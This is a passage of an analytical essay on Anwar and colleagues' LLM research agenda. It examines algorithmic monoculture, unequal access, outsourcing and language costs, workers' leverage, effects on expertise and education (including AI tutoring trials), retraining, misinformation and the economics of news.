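Anwar and colleagues also present open models as a way to prevent "algorithmic monoculture", their name for a market with one or a few sellers. The paper they cite for the term, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), instead studies decision-makers who all rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

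If both firms use the algorithm to rank applicants, the second firm to hire gets the runner-up from a list whose errors have already misled the first. Its own recruiter would have judged the applicants independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Their model has a single supplier of the algorithm but no price for it, so the harm is poor hiring rather than monopoly profit.

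The size of that harm was an open question until Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that the people hired are worth at least half as much as those hired under the best possible arrangement. This result, which they call reassuring, holds for any number of firms, as long as each source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than wrongly.

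Competition among sellers does not remove the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had picked a quarter of applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75 to the power of 20).

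Random picking is an extreme comparison, because 20 careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that any finding of too much agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Still, the agenda combines two problems that need different solutions, since open models could lower prices while employers kept rejecting the same people.

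### The intelligence divide

Anwar and colleagues ask whether unequal access to the most capable models will create an "intelligence divide" (172) and how to give people of all backgrounds access (171). Price is the most obvious barrier, and cheap open models have lowered it. For many users, the remaining capability gap between open and closed models matters little. Mozilla finds that both can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Closed models can also do tasks that take 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach that level about four months later.

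Companies and governments create other barriers. OpenAI gave a few businesses, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. Korinek and Vipra note that Google and Anthropic delayed the release of their first models in Europe, and they warn that heavy regulation could leave Europe with less access to AI than other regions. The United States also limits China's access to advanced chips, and China's response includes a $47.5 billion state-backed fund for its own chip industry. Despite these controls, a Chinese lab has produced the best open-weight model.

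The widest gap may be between AI companies and everyone else. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A few months' lead would matter most in AI research, where a lab can use a better model to build the next one.

How much people lose by lacking access to the models depends on how much the models would help them in their work. The agenda cites a 2023 experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task more than 50 percent faster. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the experiment tested one short task and a tool that suggested code while the programmer typed.

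Faster coding also does not automatically lead to more finished software. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find users for it. Programmers without the best tools may therefore lag less in finished products than in lines of code. That would change if AI also took over the later steps.

### Lost outsourcing and costly languages

For poorer countries, Anwar and colleagues worry first about outsourced work such as call centers (177). If AI can answer routine calls, companies in rich countries have less reason to pay people abroad to answer them. The Philippines is especially exposed, because its contact centers and other outsourcing firms employ more than a million people.

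Anwar and colleagues do not estimate how many of these jobs could disappear, or how fast. The change may be gradual, since the Chinese customer service firm that Wu studied still needed human agents after two years with its own AI model, but a single firm is weak evidence.

A country can also lose without losing any jobs if its terms of trade worsen, meaning that the prices of its exports fall relative to the prices of its imports. If a company abroad pays the country's call centres $4 per call and AI brings the price down to $2, the country has to handle twice as many calls to buy the same amount of imported medicine. The loss is smaller if AI also makes the medicine cheaper, so the outcome depends on which prices fall more. Anwar and colleagues also expect many of the profits from leading models to go to rich countries, where most of the companies that make them are based.

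Poorer countries could still gain as users. Anwar et al. note that India and Brazil were the second and third largest sources of visits to ChatGPT, but this partly reflects their large populations. In Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index*, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age people, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. These figures cover only one company's product, and people in poorer countries may prefer cheaper ones.

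Language models also cost more to use in some languages, because developers usually charge by the token and their software splits text in those languages into many more tokens than the same text in English. ChatGPT could cost up to 15 times as much in some languages, according to the agenda. Developers can partly fix this problem. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that a new method of splitting text reduced the number of tokens for a sample in Gujarati by a factor of 4.4.

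Quality is harder to equalize across languages, because some have little text to train on. For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models the same exam questions in 29 languages and found score gaps of up to 24.3 percent between languages with a lot of training text and those with little. Newer models may do better. Anwar and colleagues also warn that a model that behaves safely in English may behave less safely in other languages.

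Companies have little commercial reason to close these gaps for small languages, so others may have to. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Models like this suggest one answer to question 178, about people with poor internet connections, though a tool that recognizes diseased leaves does much less than a general assistant.

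### Workers who can say no

Automation could also take away skilled workers' power to refuse harmful work, a loss that income statistics don't measure. Anwar and colleagues point out in question 176 that anyone who wants to use AI for harm currently needs skilled people to build and run it, and those people can refuse. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. If AI did the engineers' work, an employer could ignore their objections. Such refusals were never a very strong check, since other contractors continued the work on Maven. Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests, but then the developer, rather than individual engineers, decides what to refuse.

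*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to society as a whole. David Krueger co-wrote both that paper and the agenda. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want. People could end up with little influence over the result even if no AI system seized power and each employer or ministry sensibly decided to use AI.

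One objection is that people have sources of influence other than their work. Retired people produce little for the market, yet they vote, own property and often do well in government budgets. Citizens with their own AI advisers might even get better at defending their interests. But retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers expect to retire themselves. No country has yet tested whether votes and property rights would survive if the government needed almost nobody's labor.

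## Skill, education and reliable information

Anwar and colleagues see three economic problems for education. Almost every white-collar worker may have to learn to use LLMs, including how to judge the quality of their output. Schools have to rethink teaching and assessment because chatbots can do students' homework. Some skills that people have spent years acquiring may lose their market value.

### What expertise will be worth

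The worry about existing skills comes from early trials in which less skilled workers gained more from LLMs than highly skilled ones. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments by Noy and Zhang on professional writing and by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on consulting. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the same pattern in customer support, though Anwar and colleagues cite that study only as an example of AI that helps workers. They reason that if AI brings novices closer to experts, employers may eventually pay experts less, and hire and train fewer of them.

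A 2024 trial with tutors had a similar result. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 elementary school students to a human tutor working alone or one who received suggestions from an AI tool, Tutor CoPilot. The suggestions made students four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to nine points more likely if their tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings.

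Such trials measure what workers produce, not what they earn. Suppose a novice writes four reports a day and an expert eight, and AI raises their output to seven and nine. The expert's lead shrinks from 100 percent to 29 percent, but she also writes more. If she is paid by the report, she loses income only if the price of a report falls by more than 11 percent. That could happen if AI allowed many more people to enter her profession.

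AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines take over the simpler tasks in a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. They argue that when machines take over the hardest tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls. Their formal paper, *Expertise*, adds that the same task can be expert work in one occupation and routine in another. Drafting a standard contract might be the hardest thing a paralegal does and the easiest thing a senior lawyer does. AI that drafts contracts could then lower the paralegal's pay and raise the lawyer's.

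On this account, Anwar and colleagues are right about jobs in which AI supplies the expertise, as Tutor CoPilot did for weaker tutors, but wrong about those in which it takes over the routine work. Employment records so far better fit AI taking over routine work. The shortfall in US payroll records is among workers aged 22 to 25, whereas employers would have reason to replace experienced staff with cheaper novices if AI mainly devalued experience. This is weak support, because nobody has established that AI caused the shortfall, and base pay has barely moved, although the theory predicts that it should change.

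Experience may also help people learn from AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study by Autor and colleagues of an AI drafting assistant for patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used it did better work afterwards without it, but junior lawyers did not. So today's experts might keep their advantage while the next generation has trouble acquiring it.

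### How AI helps and harms learning

Students can do better on practice problems with AI and still learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent and the version with hints by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. The version with hints largely avoided this loss, but its users did not clearly learn more than students without AI.

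Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes, economists at Middlebury College, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in some computer labs and banned it in others. On a test taken without AI right afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

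The benefit seems to depend on whether students do the thinking themselves. Students who had used AI mainly to explain things were still ahead a week later, but those who had let it write for them were not, although only a handful did so, and by their own choice. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly steered some learners toward using the same AI tool as a tutor. Test scores rose in four of them. In a study of Chinese secondary students, the losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students performed equally well.

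Anwar and colleagues ask in question 179 whether LLMs could improve education in poorer countries, and suggest LLMs might ease teacher shortages. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested this for the World Bank at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. They held a lottery among students who wanted to join a six-week after-school program. Winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where pairs shared a computer and practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the first prompt and kept the students on task.

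Winning a place raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Scores on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had, rose by nearly as much. Students who were already doing well and those from better-off families gained more. De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a large figure partly because students learn little in an ordinary year. The trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. It also does not show that LLMs can replace teachers, since teachers ran every session.

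*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the company Handshake AI, compared AI tutors with human tutors. The 2,383 participants took a test modeled on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by 0.6 points less than those with human tutors. The gap between AI and human tutors was small enough to meet the researchers' standard for equivalence overall and in mathematics, but not in the verbal section. One of the AI tutors cost 7 cents per session to run. Participants took the second test straight after the tutoring, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later.

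It also doesn't show what happens when students can ignore the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied this in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. They believe it is the largest and longest trial of AI tutoring in public schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics practiced on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which offers hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software.

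The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and by an estimated 0.14 for students who took part for a full year. Earlier research suggests that the same hours on Khan Academy without AI would have raised scores about as much. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but even in sessions where they got an answer wrong, the typical student wrote to it just 17 percent of the time. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

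A second experiment in the same district gave students a stronger reason to ask for help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, had more than 6,000 students use practice software with or without an AI tutor. Some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on. In this group, students with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type of exercise they had practiced, a marginally significant difference. The rule without the tutor produced no clear gain.

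### What slows schools down

In question 175, Anwar and colleagues ask what impedes the use of LLMs in schools, and they point to poor technological readiness. De Simone and colleagues chose schools that already had computer labs, but power cuts and lost connections still disrupted the sessions.

Richer countries have milder versions of these problems. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor called Medly, which students in English secondary schools used for four weeks to revise science. Those students scored about 2.6 marks higher on a 35-mark test than students who revised in their own way, but 31 percent of the original 929 students never took the final test. Teachers reported trouble with logins and mobile devices, though survey responses came from only 6 of the 39 teacher-run trials.

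Most such obstacles were absent in Tennessee, where the software was free and students used it in compulsory lessons, but students seldom asked for help. Khan Academy's leaders have conceded that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned the site so that the tutor starts by itself.

Schools also struggle to keep their evidence current. Harrison and colleagues point out that an AI product may change substantially before researchers publish a trial of it. The Turkish and Nigerian trials used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. A newer model may explain algebra better, but it can also do more of the homework, so the old warning against letting AI do students' work probably still applies.

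Assessment is harder to fix with better software. In the Middlebury experiment, students who let AI write their essays received grades 1.5 standard deviations higher than students who worked without AI. When the same students wrote without help a week later, the advantage was gone. A school that grades work done at home may therefore be giving its best marks to students who have learned little, and will need some supervised work to find out who has learned the material.

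### What retraining can do

Anwar and colleagues also ask how to retrain workers whom AI displaces (174). Earlier government programs offer some guidance. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who took federally funded job training in the United States from 2012 to 2024 with similar workers who had received only help with their job search. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to moves into less exposed work, and less to courses that taught skills for working with AI.

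In the first version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than those who took more general training. But they estimated that people in 25 to 40 percent of occupations could earn more by moving into AI-intensive work. A displaced office clerk would often, but not always, do better to train for a job that AI affects less.

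These figures may overstate the gains from training in a future wave of layoffs. The people who enrolled may have been more determined than those who only looked for work. They also had fairly low incomes, and their most common exposed occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so the results may not carry over to programmers or lawyers. Most importantly, the gains came largely from years when employers were short of workers. If AI displaced many people at once, they would be competing for the same openings.

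Many exposed workers have advantages when changing jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* ranks 300 occupations by workers' means of coping with a job change. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million have above-average prospects by this measure. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs, which makes them the obvious first priority for retraining programs. However, the index covers only the workers' own circumstances and cannot predict how many jobs will be open to them.

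### Persuasion and misinformation

People also need reliable information after they leave school. Anwar and colleagues discuss misinformation in Section 4.2.1 as a form of deliberate misuse (questions 145 to 149), not in their economic section. They fear that LLMs will make propaganda cheap to produce and easy to tailor to each reader. Their questions include how to trace AI-generated text (for instance, with hidden patterns called watermarks), how to protect people from deepfakes, and whether LLMs can help correct falsehoods.

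Anwar and colleagues cite studies that found LLMs could write deceptive stories about as persuasive as those people write. Another study they cite found LLMs running networks of fake social media accounts that spread coordinated messages. Neither result shows how many readers such campaigns persuade, and Anwar and colleagues call for research on how widely propagandists will use LLMs and how effective that use will be.

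Anwar and colleagues worry about tailored content because LLMs already tend to select content that suits what a user seems to want, and a propagandist could exploit this. Deepfakes can harm individuals as well as public debate, since a fake sexual image can hurt the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake. As a defense, Anwar and colleagues point to online communities whose members check claims together. LLMs might help these communities by explaining why a claim is false and finding sources that show it.

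### Who pays for reliable information

AI could also reduce the supply of reliable information without misleading anyone, a possibility that the agenda's economic section leaves out. News outlets spend a lot to report stories that others can repeat at almost no cost, and they recover the money from readers through advertising and subscriptions. If a chatbot summarizes a story, people can learn what they wanted to know without visiting the outlet that paid for it. This is a general equilibrium effect, like the translator's loss of income, because it can hurt even a newspaper that doesn't use AI.

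In the simplest case, an outlet can afford a story if

r × V × (1 − d) ≥ F

where r is its revenue per visit, V is the number of visits it would get without AI, d is the share of those visits that AI answers replace, and F is the cost of reporting. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and would attract a million visits worth 3 cents each. It earns $30,000 and is worth doing. If AI answers replace half the visits, it earns $15,000 and the outlet drops it, even though just as many people would have learned from it. Chatbots then have less to draw on as well, so their answers may get worse.

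Propaganda is less vulnerable to a fall in visits, because its sponsors fund it to persuade people and do not need revenue from visitors. Such a fall could therefore raise the share of false material even if nobody produced more of it. Watermarks would not help, since the AI answers that cause the fall can be accurate and openly labeled.

AI companies could offset the loss by paying outlets for the reporting they use. In the example, $5,000 would be enough to save the investigation. AI could also save it by making reporting a quarter cheaper, for instance by searching through documents. Savings like that are plausible for work with public records but harder to imagine when a reporter has to win the trust of a frightened source.
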